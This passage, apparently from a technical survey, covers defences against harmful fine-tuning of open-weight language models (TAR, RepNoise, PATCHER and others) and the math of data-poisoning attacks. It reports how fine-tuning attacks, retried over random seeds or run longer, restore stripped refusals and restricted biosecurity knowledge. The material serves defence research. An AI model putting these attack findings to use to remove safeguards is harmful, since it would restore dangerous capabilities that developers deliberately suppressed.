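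SEAL compares less favourably with training on a smaller random sample. On Merlinite-7B, training on a random 20% of the data improved the safety results by 15.2 points over training on all of it. SEAL, which selected 80% of the data, improved them by 15.7 points when Pythia-2.8B learned the scores and by 19.1 points when the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training less, which leaves the original refusals more intact. Training on the random 20% took 3 hours, while learning the scores and then fine-tuning took 27 hours with Pythia and 33 with Phi-3. SEAL improved the results on ordinary instructions more, by 4.8 and 5.8 points, compared with 2.9 for the random 20%.

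Shen and colleagues also tried a fine-tuning dataset with no deliberately unsafe examples. SEAL then improved the average result by only 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for random selection. The unsafe examples in the main test came from an existing dataset, so the results don't show how well SEAL would work against examples designed to get high scores.

### Simulating the attacker's fine-tuning

TAR's inner problem is also fine-tuning, but its outer variables are the weights from which the fine-tuning starts. The developer solves

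minimise λ · (average of L_T(attack(w)) over simulated attacks) + L_R(w), over w.

Here attack(w) is the weights after a simulated attacker fine-tunes w. The tampering loss L_T is low if the safeguard still works after the attack. The retention loss L_R preserves the model's ordinary abilities by combining the usual loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on that text.

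If the attacker's loss had a single minimum and the attacker trained until reaching it, every starting point would lead to the same model, and the developer's preparation would make no difference. TAR therefore relies on the attacker stopping early or getting stuck. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker's training is limited, for example to 500 steps, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model without safeguards.

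Each simulated attack ran for 64 steps, and the data varied between attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues measured L_T at several points along each run, so one run also served as a set of shorter attacks. They repeated this for 750 outer steps in the main experiments.

TAR uses a first-order approximation. It computes the gradient of L_T at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original weights, as if the attack's change to the weights did not depend on their starting values. Exact unrolling would carry the derivative back through all 64 steps.

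A model with two weights illustrates the error in this approximation. Suppose the attacker minimises w₁²/2 with a step size of 0.1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. Each step multiplies w₁ by 0.9, so after ten steps only 35% of any change the developer made to w₁ remains, while all of a change to w₂ remains. If the gradient of L_T at the attacked weights is (1, 1), the true hypergradient is (0.35, 1), but the approximation gives (1, 1). The developer then changes w₁ too much relative to w₂, even though the attacker's training undoes most of the change to w₁. After 64 steps, only about 0.1% of that change would remain.

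The choice of L_T matters too. An earlier method was designed to raise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps of the attack, but the loss stayed low in later steps. They had more success with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible next tokens. Training the model to have high entropy after an attack eventually kept the simulated attacker from making progress at any of the 64 steps. For refusals, they used a loss that is low when the attacked model favours refusals over harmful answers more strongly than the original model does.

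### Resistance and the loss of ordinary ability

Most of the experiments concerned restricted knowledge rather than refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues first disrupted the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on texts about three sensitive subjects, and then applied TAR. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions that measure related expert knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Figures for attacks are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Ordinary ability is accuracy on a broad test of other subjects before any attack.

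| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Best other method, after attacks | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| Ordinary ability, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary ability, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

Only TAR kept accuracy after attacks near the level of guessing, but it lowered ordinary ability by 10.6 points on average. In the biosecurity case, the model lost about 30% of its margin over guessing. Reducing λ from 4 to 1 restored ordinary ability to 62.5% and raised accuracy after attacks only from 35.2% to 39.9%.

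The results for refusals were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against models trained with TAR and 72.5% against those with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's score in a test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3.

Tamirisa and colleagues also found that when accuracy on restricted knowledge stayed low after an attack, ordinary ability was low as well, because the attack had damaged the whole model. They consider this acceptable because the attacker has to repair the damage, but they warn that honest users could ruin their models by fine-tuning on data that happen to include restricted material. Fine-tuning on economics texts, however, raised accuracy on economics questions by 5 points without restoring much restricted knowledge.

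### Independent tests of durability

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested published models protected by TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise. They repeated attacks from the original papers, changing only the random order of the training data. For each of three attacks that TAR had reportedly resisted at least in part, the most successful of five runs restored accuracy on the biosecurity questions to more than 60%. Ordinary changes to training software and settings also greatly affected the results.

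Random variation helps an attacker, who can try again and keep the best result. If an attack works in one run out of five, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Averages over different attacks are misleading for the same reason. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two restore it to 70%. The average is only 28%, but an attacker who tries them all gets 70%. Qi and colleagues object that the first version of the TAR paper gave such an average as its main result, although most of its 28 attacks were variations on one approach and only two were of the most effective kind.

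The tests also showed that an outer loss can fail to measure what it was meant to measure. An early TAR model seemed to have lost its restricted knowledge, but its accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% when Qi and colleagues changed the format of the questions and read its full answers. Some knowledge also returned after fine-tuning on data that did not contain it, so the defence had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it. A later TAR model no longer had the problem with question formats, but it was too cautious with harmless biology questions.

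Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an updated version of their paper. They traced the formatting problem to restricted material in the data meant to preserve ordinary ability, and retrained their models on cleaned data. They also found a software bug that had made their tests reuse data orders from training. After fixing it, they confirmed that resistance varied between runs at 1,000 steps, but found it consistent up to 500 steps against nearly all of their attacks. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, down from up to 5,000 in the original paper. Qi and colleagues' repeated attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so they don't contradict the narrower claim, though an attacker can easily double the length of a short training run.

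*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) reports that its own method, RepNoise, is very sensitive to its settings and the random seed. In the same setting, the defence withstood three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later tests suggest that training against simulated attacks can slow harmful fine-tuning, but they don't support claims of lasting protection. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct protected by TAR and four with other defences. It tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack, and counted only attacks that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

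Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, kept the attack the same but ran it for longer. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, giving 72 runs. All 72 models ended more harmful than they were at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same scale. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and some other attacks succeeded only by damaging general ability. The researchers did not test TAR, but they include it in their review of fifteen defences. They argue that all fifteen share a basic weakness, because they prepare for a limited attacker, and an attacker can keep training once the weights are public.

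A defender can respond by simulating longer attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that longer simulations made TAR's resistance last longer, but TAR needs a new simulated attack for every update. PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reuses each attack many times. It fine-tunes the current model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 steps, it holds δ fixed and minimises

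½ · (loss on safe answers at w + δ) + ½ · (loss on safe answers at w).

It then simulates a new attack, for 15 rounds in all.

The paper bounds the relative error in the defender's gradient, for small step sizes η, by roughly

η · (a · T + b · (T − T′)),

where T is the number of steps in the real attack, T′ is the number in the simulation, and a and b depend mainly on how sharply the losses curve. Longer simulations reduce the term with b. The term with a comes from the first-order approximation and remains even when T′ = T. The proof assumes that the simulated and real attackers use the same data and plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used the AdamW optimiser and often different data.

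The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. After applying each defence, the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful data and counted how often it fully complied with harmful requests. The table gives the results, in per cent, for one set of test requests.

| Defence | Attack data from the source used in training | Second source | Third source |
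|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on refusals | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER did very well against familiar data, but its advantage almost disappeared with the third source. Its protection also weakened as the attack dataset grew. TAR did worse than ordinary refusal training in every column, though this was a competitor's test on a much smaller model than the original paper used. PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with 2.5 for TAR and 1 for ordinary refusal training. Running the attack and the defence in parallel cut PATCHER's time to 1.55 hours, with similar results on most of the tests.

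*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, so that the model never learns the restricted material. This avoids the two-level problem, and the developer doesn't have to predict how an attacker will fine-tune the model. But filtering doesn't protect the model's refusals from fine-tuning, so it offers less protection against harmful requests that the model can answer from everyday knowledge.

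## What the two-level problem costs to solve, and when methods converge

MetaPoison unrolled only two training steps, and TAR dropped part of the hypergradient, both to save computation. A two-level method needs the inner solution, or something close to it, each time it updates the outer variables. If training the network in the inner problem takes an hour and the outer problem takes 1,000 steps, the training alone takes about six weeks.

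The hypergradient adds to this because it depends on the Hessian, the matrix of the inner objective's second derivatives. The Hessian has 16 entries for a model with 4 parameters and 10¹⁴ for one with ten million, which is small for a modern network. At four bytes per entry, the larger matrix takes up 400 terabytes. This was not a problem for the grid detector because it has four coefficients and a closed formula for their response. For larger models, researchers have to avoid the matrix or approximate it.

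### Solving the linear system without the matrix

Implicit differentiation needs only one vector v, the solution of Hv = b, where H is the Hessian and b is the gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, point out that software can multiply H by a vector with about as much computation as one gradient takes, without storing H. If we move the weights a short way in some direction and compute the gradient again, the change in the gradient divided by the length of the move is roughly H times that direction.

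The simplest solver starts with v = 0 and repeatedly replaces v with v + b − Hv. After K rounds this gives the first K terms of an infinite series for the solution, so researchers call it a truncated series. Suppose a model has two weights, H is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, and b = (1, 1). The exact solution is (1, 100). The series gives (1, 1) after one round and (1, 2.97) after three. The error in the second entry shrinks by only 1% per round, so that entry comes within 1% of its true value after about 458 rounds.

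The conjugate gradient method uses the same products but picks each direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it needs at most as many steps as H has distinct curvatures, which is two in this example. A real network's curvatures span a huge range, so three or ten steps again leave an error. Many practitioners approximate further by replacing H with the identity matrix, which amounts to unrolling a single step and gives (1, 1) here.

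Liao and colleagues compared these approximations on linear regression with 100 training examples, where they could compute the exact answer. The table gives the relative error in the inverse Hessian.

| Approximation | 10 weights | 100 weights | 500 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix | 17% | 39% | 49% |
| Series, 3 terms | 11% | 25% | 80% |
| Series, 50 terms | 0.01% | 0.56% | 14% |
| Conjugate gradients, 3 steps | 0.11% | 7.5% | 30% |
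| Conjugate gradients, 10 steps | 0.06% | 0.09% | 7.8% |
| KFAC | 0.76% | 0.76% | 0.76% |

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) approximates the Hessian itself. It ignores interactions between layers, and within each layer it replaces an average of products with a product of averages. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. KFAC instead stores two matrices of a million entries each, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs, and inverts them separately. The replacement is inexact when the two factors in the product vary together. If both are 1 for one training example and 3 for another, the average product is 5 but the product of the averages is 4.

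The table makes KFAC look better than it usually would, because its approximation is exact, apart from sampling noise, in linear regression with squared error. The tests on neural networks are more informative. Liao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs, some of which had random wrong labels, and used a trusted set to learn a weight for each example. Three existing algorithms reached a lower test loss in less time when KFAC replaced their solvers, though the advantage was smaller on simpler models. Reusing the same curvature matrices for ten steps cut the time per step from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds but raised the best test loss from 1.24 to 1.35.

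### Slow inner training, short unrolling and warm starts

The factor of 0.99 also affects how long training takes. If each training step multiplies the distance to the inner solution by 0.99, as gradient descent with a step size of 1 does for the second weight above, cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes about 458 steps, because 0.99⁴⁵⁸ ≈ 0.01.

Unrolling the last K steps of a finished training run gives the same estimate as K terms of the series. With a factor of 0.99, one step recovers 1% of the inner solution's response, ten steps recover about 10%, and a hundred recover 63%. The factor was 0.5 in the one-weight example near the start, so three steps already gave −1.75, close to the full response of −2.

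This bias can change the hypergradient's direction as well as shorten it, because weights converge at different rates. If they all converged at the same rate, a larger outer step would compensate. In the two-weight example, three steps recover the whole response of the first weight but only 3% of the second's. An attacker who relied on this estimate would mostly overlook the poison's slow effects, even where these eventually do the most damage.

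Unrolling more steps takes more memory. Ten million weights occupy 40 megabytes, so storing them for 458 steps takes about 18 gigabytes, not counting the network's intermediate values.

A warm start saves inner steps by beginning each training run from the previous inner solution. If an update to the outer variables moves the inner solution by 1% of its distance from the usual starting point, a warm start saves the 458 steps needed to get that close from scratch. Grazzi and colleagues proved that warm starts are not essential for the best convergence rates, although researchers had thought they were. Their method starts every inner run from scratch and matches those rates, except for a logarithmic factor when it computes gradients on all the data.

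Warm starts can also be impractical. In one experiment, the inner problem consisted of small image-classification tasks drawn from 7.6 million possible tasks. Storing a solution for every task would have taken 122 gigabytes. No task came up more than three times in a run of 6,250 outer steps, so the stored solutions were out of date by the time the method reused them and made no visible difference.

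### Penalty methods

Penalty methods, such as the one in SEAL, need no second derivatives. Their general form is

minimise F(λ, w) + γ · (G(λ, w) − the lowest value of G for this λ), over λ and w.

For a given λ, the method finds the w that minimises the whole expression and also the ordinary inner solution ŵ. The derivative with respect to λ is then

∂F/∂λ + γ · (∂G/∂λ at w − ∂G/∂λ at ŵ),

which contains only first derivatives. In the one-weight example at λ = 0, the true hypergradient is −2. This formula gives −0.88 with γ = 1, −1.78 with γ = 10 and −1.98 with γ = 100.

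The formula is accurate with γ = 100, but it multiplies the difference between 1.98 and 2 by a hundred, along with any random error in either number. The expression also becomes about a hundred times more sharply curved in w, so gradient descent must take much smaller steps. Liao and colleagues add that the extra variables and constraints can make penalty methods less competitive in large-scale training on random batches.

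### What the convergence theorem promises

With the inner problem solved exactly, the outer loss is f(λ) = F(λ, ŵ(λ)). The standard theorem assumes that the inner objective is smooth and strongly convex for every allowed λ, which guarantees a single inner solution and steady progress towards it. It also assumes that the outer objective is smooth and does not change too fast with w, and that the second derivatives of the inner objective change gradually. The hypergradient then exists everywhere, and moving λ by some distance changes it by at most a constant L times that distance.

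If λ is the strength of a penalty on the weights, these assumptions may require λ to stay above a positive lower limit, because the inner problem may not be strongly convex without the penalty.

In the version that Grazzi and colleagues prove for exact gradients, outer step number s uses a number of inner steps proportional to log(s + 1), and the same number for the linear system. The inner error then shrinks fast enough that the squared errors in the hypergradient add up to a finite total, however long the run. With an outer step size α of at most 1/L, the result after S steps is

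average of ‖∇f‖² over the S steps ≤ (8Δ + E) / (αS),

where Δ is the difference between the starting value of f and its lowest value, and E bounds the effect of the inexact hypergradients. If λ has limits, a version of the gradient that respects them takes the place of ∇f.

To make the hypergradient ten times smaller, the method needs about a hundred times as many outer steps. If it estimates every derivative from random samples of the data, it needs about 10,000 times as many samples. The first analysis of this kind, by Ghadimi and Wang in 2018, gave a figure of a million times as many samples. Some later methods need only about a thousand times as many, under additional assumptions.

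These rates leave out constants that can be very large. The bounds depend on κ = 1/(1 − q), where q is the contraction factor, so q = 0.99 gives κ = 100. The bound for exact gradients grows as κ⁵, which is 10¹⁰ in this case. The bound for random samples grows as κ¹⁶, although a stronger assumption and different settings reduce this to κ⁹. Real runs need far less computation than these bounds suggest. Grazzi and colleagues note that theoretical settings are often too conservative, and they used random search to choose the settings for their poisoning experiment.

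A small hypergradient also doesn't guarantee a good solution. In the one-weight example, the best penalty is λ = 1, where the outer loss is zero. At λ = 99, the fitted weight is 0.02 and the outer loss is 0.48, but the hypergradient is only 0.0002, so this point counts as nearly stationary under the theorem. FLORAL's stability theorem similarly doesn't establish that the nearby equilibrium is a good one.

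### When training has many solutions

Deep networks violate strong convexity, and so do some very simple models. Suppose a model has two weights and its training loss is

G = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives a loss of zero. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so it reaches (0.5, 0.5) from (0, 0), but it stays at (1, 0) if it starts there. All four entries of the Hessian are 2, so it has no inverse, and the usual hypergradient formula fails because it needs one.

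Now let the outer loss be (w₁ − λ)², with λ and both weights between 0 and 1. The value of λ = 0.9 depends on which solution training finds. From (0, 0) the outer loss is 0.16, and from (1, 0) it is 0.01. There are two common ways to make the problem well defined:

- The optimistic version assumes that training finds the inner solution with the lowest outer loss. Every λ then scores zero, because w₁ = λ is among the solutions.
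- The pessimistic version assumes that training finds the solution with the highest outer loss. The best choice is λ = 0.5, with a worst-case loss of 0.25, while λ = 0.9 scores 0.81.

A defender who wants a guarantee needs the pessimistic version of the defender's problem. For an attacker who maximises the victim's loss, the optimistic version assumes that training produces the solution most useful to the attack. This assumption can overstate the damage, so the optimistic version is the cautious choice for measuring vulnerability.

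Penalty methods normally solve the optimistic version, because they choose w and λ together. In the example, the penalty method gives an outer loss of zero for λ = 0.9, but ordinary training from zero weights then gives 0.16. MetaPoison addresses the same difficulty in practice by averaging over 24 networks.

In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset (2026) extend the theory to inner problems that are convex but may have many solutions, including problems with hinge losses or penalties on absolute values. They add a small squared penalty to give the inner problem a single solution, and smooth out the corners in its objective. They then find nearly stationary points of this modified problem while reducing both changes towards zero. Any limit of these points is stationary for the original problem if certain conditions hold near that limit. Earlier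 results of this kind needed such conditions everywhere.

The main condition is that the inner solution is locally unique. A weaker form of the result needs only that all the inner solutions give the same outer loss nearby. The two-weight example meets neither condition. The squared penalty would select (0.5, 0.5), but the victim's training might not.

Solla and Royset also describe other researchers' penalty methods, which allow nonconvex inner problems as long as the inner loss rises quickly enough away from its minimisers. The two-weight loss meets this condition because it equals twice the squared distance to the nearest solution. The condition helps a method reach some inner solution but doesn't determine which one ordinary training would reach.

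### Hardness

Finding the best solution is difficult even when both levels are linear. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard proved in 1992 that these problems are strongly NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for them would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm.

Linear bilevel problems are hard because they can express any problem of yes-or-no choices under linear constraints. Suppose the inner problem is to maximise w subject to w ≤ λ and w ≤ 1 − λ. Its solution is the smaller of λ and 1 − λ. For λ between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends, so a large penalty on w in the outer objective forces λ to be 0 or 1. A problem with many yes-or-no choices can use one such λ for each choice.

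When the inner problem is nonconvex, even evaluating one choice of λ can be intractable, because it requires the best inner solution. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three simple threshold units can fit a given set of examples. Solla and Royset cite a result that even finding a stationary point can be intractable when the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex.

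These results describe the worst case, and gradient methods often find damaging attacks quickly. But a fast method that finds the most damaging attack on every dataset is unlikely to exist.

### How the solver changes the apparent strength of an attack

A weak solver produces a weak attack, and a defence tested against it looks stronger than it is. Grazzi and colleagues compared solvers on one poisoning problem with MNIST digits. The attacker could add a limited amount of noise to 9,000 randomly chosen images out of 45,000 in the training set, and tried to raise the loss on 15,000 validation images. The victim was a linear classifier with a small penalty on its weights, so the inner problem was strongly convex.

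Each method could use two million gradients and Hessian-vector products, counted per training example. Grazzi and colleagues tried 200 random settings for each method, kept the one that lowered validation accuracy most, and then trained a fresh classifier on the poisoned data. BSGM is their method without warm starts, and the last three rows are variants of a method that takes one inner step per update.

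| Method | Inner steps per update | Test accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| StochBiO | 418 | 76.78% |
| Amigo | 155 | 78.01% |
| BSGM | 287 | 78.05% |
| ALSET†, inner gradients on all the data | 1 | 83.03% |
| ALSET† | 1 | 90.75% |
| ALSET | 1 | 90.89% |

Liao and colleagues' logistic regression was 92.34% accurate on clean MNIST data, so the attacks in the last two rows probably did very little. A defender who tested only with ALSET might conclude that the classifier needed no protection. The defender could not predict this problem from the convergence rates, which are the same for ALSET, StochBiO and BSGM apart from logarithmic factors. With a fixed amount of computation, a smaller number of accurate updates did much more damage than many rough ones.

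Liao and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed only how an existing attack by Lu and colleagues handled curvature. The attack added 3% poisoned data. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with the running time in hours in brackets.

| Attack | Logistic regression, MNIST | Small network, MNIST | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solver | 2.78 (0.7) | 1.48 (7.3) | 2.04 (21.5) |
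| KFAC | 5.40 (0.4) | 3.99 (3.2) | 3.44 (6.2) |
| BOME, a penalty method | 2.22 (0.4) | 1.63 (3.0) | 2.15 (5.9) |
| Flipped labels, no optimisation | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

KFAC made the attack faster and 1.7 to 2.7 times as damaging. An evaluation with the original solver would have underestimated that damage by between two-fifths and almost two-thirds.

Attackers can sometimes do better by avoiding bilevel optimisation than by using a better bilevel solver. In another test, Liao and colleagues made small changes to training images so that a network would learn little from them. A ResNet-18 trained on the original images was 92.4% accurate. A bilevel method with conjugate gradients reduced this to 78.2% in 11.5 hours, and the same method with KFAC reduced it to 42.3% in 3.8 hours. Error minimisation, which isn't a bilevel method, reduced it to 32.7% in less than half an hour. BetaPoisoning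 had already raised doubt about whether a better bilevel solver is the best choice for attacking linear classifiers.

### Exact reformulations

Finding out how bad the worst attack is requires an upper bound on the damage. For some models, the inner problem's optimality conditions can replace the inner problem exactly. This gives an ordinary single-level optimisation problem, to which a global solver can apply branch and bound. The solver divides the possible solutions into regions, computes an upper bound on the damage in each, and discards any region whose bound is below the damage of an attack it has already found.

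Moreira Costa and colleagues apply this to their poisoning problem for logistic regression. Because the victim's objective is strongly convex, a set of weights solves the inner problem exactly when the objective's gradient is zero. This condition contains the sigmoid function, which turns each point's score into a probability and is hard to bound tightly.

They remove the sigmoid with a property of the logistic loss φ(θ) = log(1 + e^θ). For any θ and any α between 0 and 1,

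φ(θ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αθ ≥ 0,

and the left side is zero only if α is the sigmoid of θ. The reformulation gives each data point its own α and requires the sum of all these left sides to be at most zero. None of them can be negative, so every one must be zero, and every α must equal the correct sigmoid. With the help of the zero-gradient equation, the requirement becomes a single convex inequality.

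The only remaining nonconvex terms are products of two unknowns, such as a weight times a scaled feature of a poisoned point. The solver replaces each product with linear bounds. For example, if u and v both lie between 0 and 1, then at u = v = 0.5 the bounds allow uv to be anything from 0 to 0.5, although its true value is 0.25. Halving both ranges reduces the largest possible error from 0.25 to 0.0625, but splits one region into four. The largest test problem, a spam dataset with 20% poison, contains about 16,000 such products.

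The experiments covered eight datasets with 64 to 1,380 training points and at most 58 features, four amounts of poison, and four versions of the formulation. None of the 128 one-hour runs proved that an attack was optimal, but the new formulation gave much better upper bounds. On a breast cancer dataset with 5% poison, the best attack found raised the victim's loss on clean data to 45.55. The upper bound was 73.8, so no attack could produce a loss more than 62% higher. This gap was 227% with the direct formulation. Across all the datasets, the new formulation's gaps ranged from about 4% to 78%.

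The gap was smallest with 5% poison on a dataset about the direction of the stock market, where the clean classifier was right only 51% of the time, so an attacker had little accuracy to reduce.

Finding a harmful attack was much easier than bounding the worst one. A local solver with five random starts averaged less than a second on every dataset except the spam one, and its attacks lowered accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. Moreira Costa and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of ridge regression with categorical features, which could solve only toy examples exactly and used a heuristic for larger ones.

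### Bounds on the number of flipped labels

Label flipping suits exact methods because each label is either flipped or not. The exact certificate for support vector machines described earlier keeps the training problem in the formulation and handles a few hundred training points. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) reach 80,136 points by solving a simpler problem. They look for the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives a chosen test point the label the attacker wants.

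They prove that even this problem is NP-complete. For small datasets, they solve it as a mixed-integer linear programme with one binary variable per training label. For large ones, they split the data into parts, solve each part separately and add up the results. The sum is a lower bound because a classifier that fits the whole relabelled dataset also fits each part, so each part must contain at least its minimum number of flips.

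However, the lower bound is often useless. If a part has fewer points than features, a linear classifier can usually fit it whatever its labels are, so that part adds nothing to the sum. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound was less than one flip. On the largest, a set of census records, it was 87, but more than half of the test points had a bound of zero, and 5% had bounds above 500. The average upper bound, which comes from training a classifier on many added copies of the target with the attacker's label, was 2,542.

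Even a high lower bound doesn't make ordinary training safe, because ordinary training doesn't have to fit every label. Suppose 100 training points have identical features, 60 with a positive label and 40 with a negative one. A perfect fit requires them all to have the same label, which takes at least 40 flips, but a classifier that follows the majority changes its prediction after 11. The upper bound may be too low for ordinary training, since the victim's training may not produce the classifier that the attacker intended. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had identified and trained a new classifier, it gave the target the desired label in 17% of cases on one dataset of handwritten digits and in nearly all cases on several other datasets.
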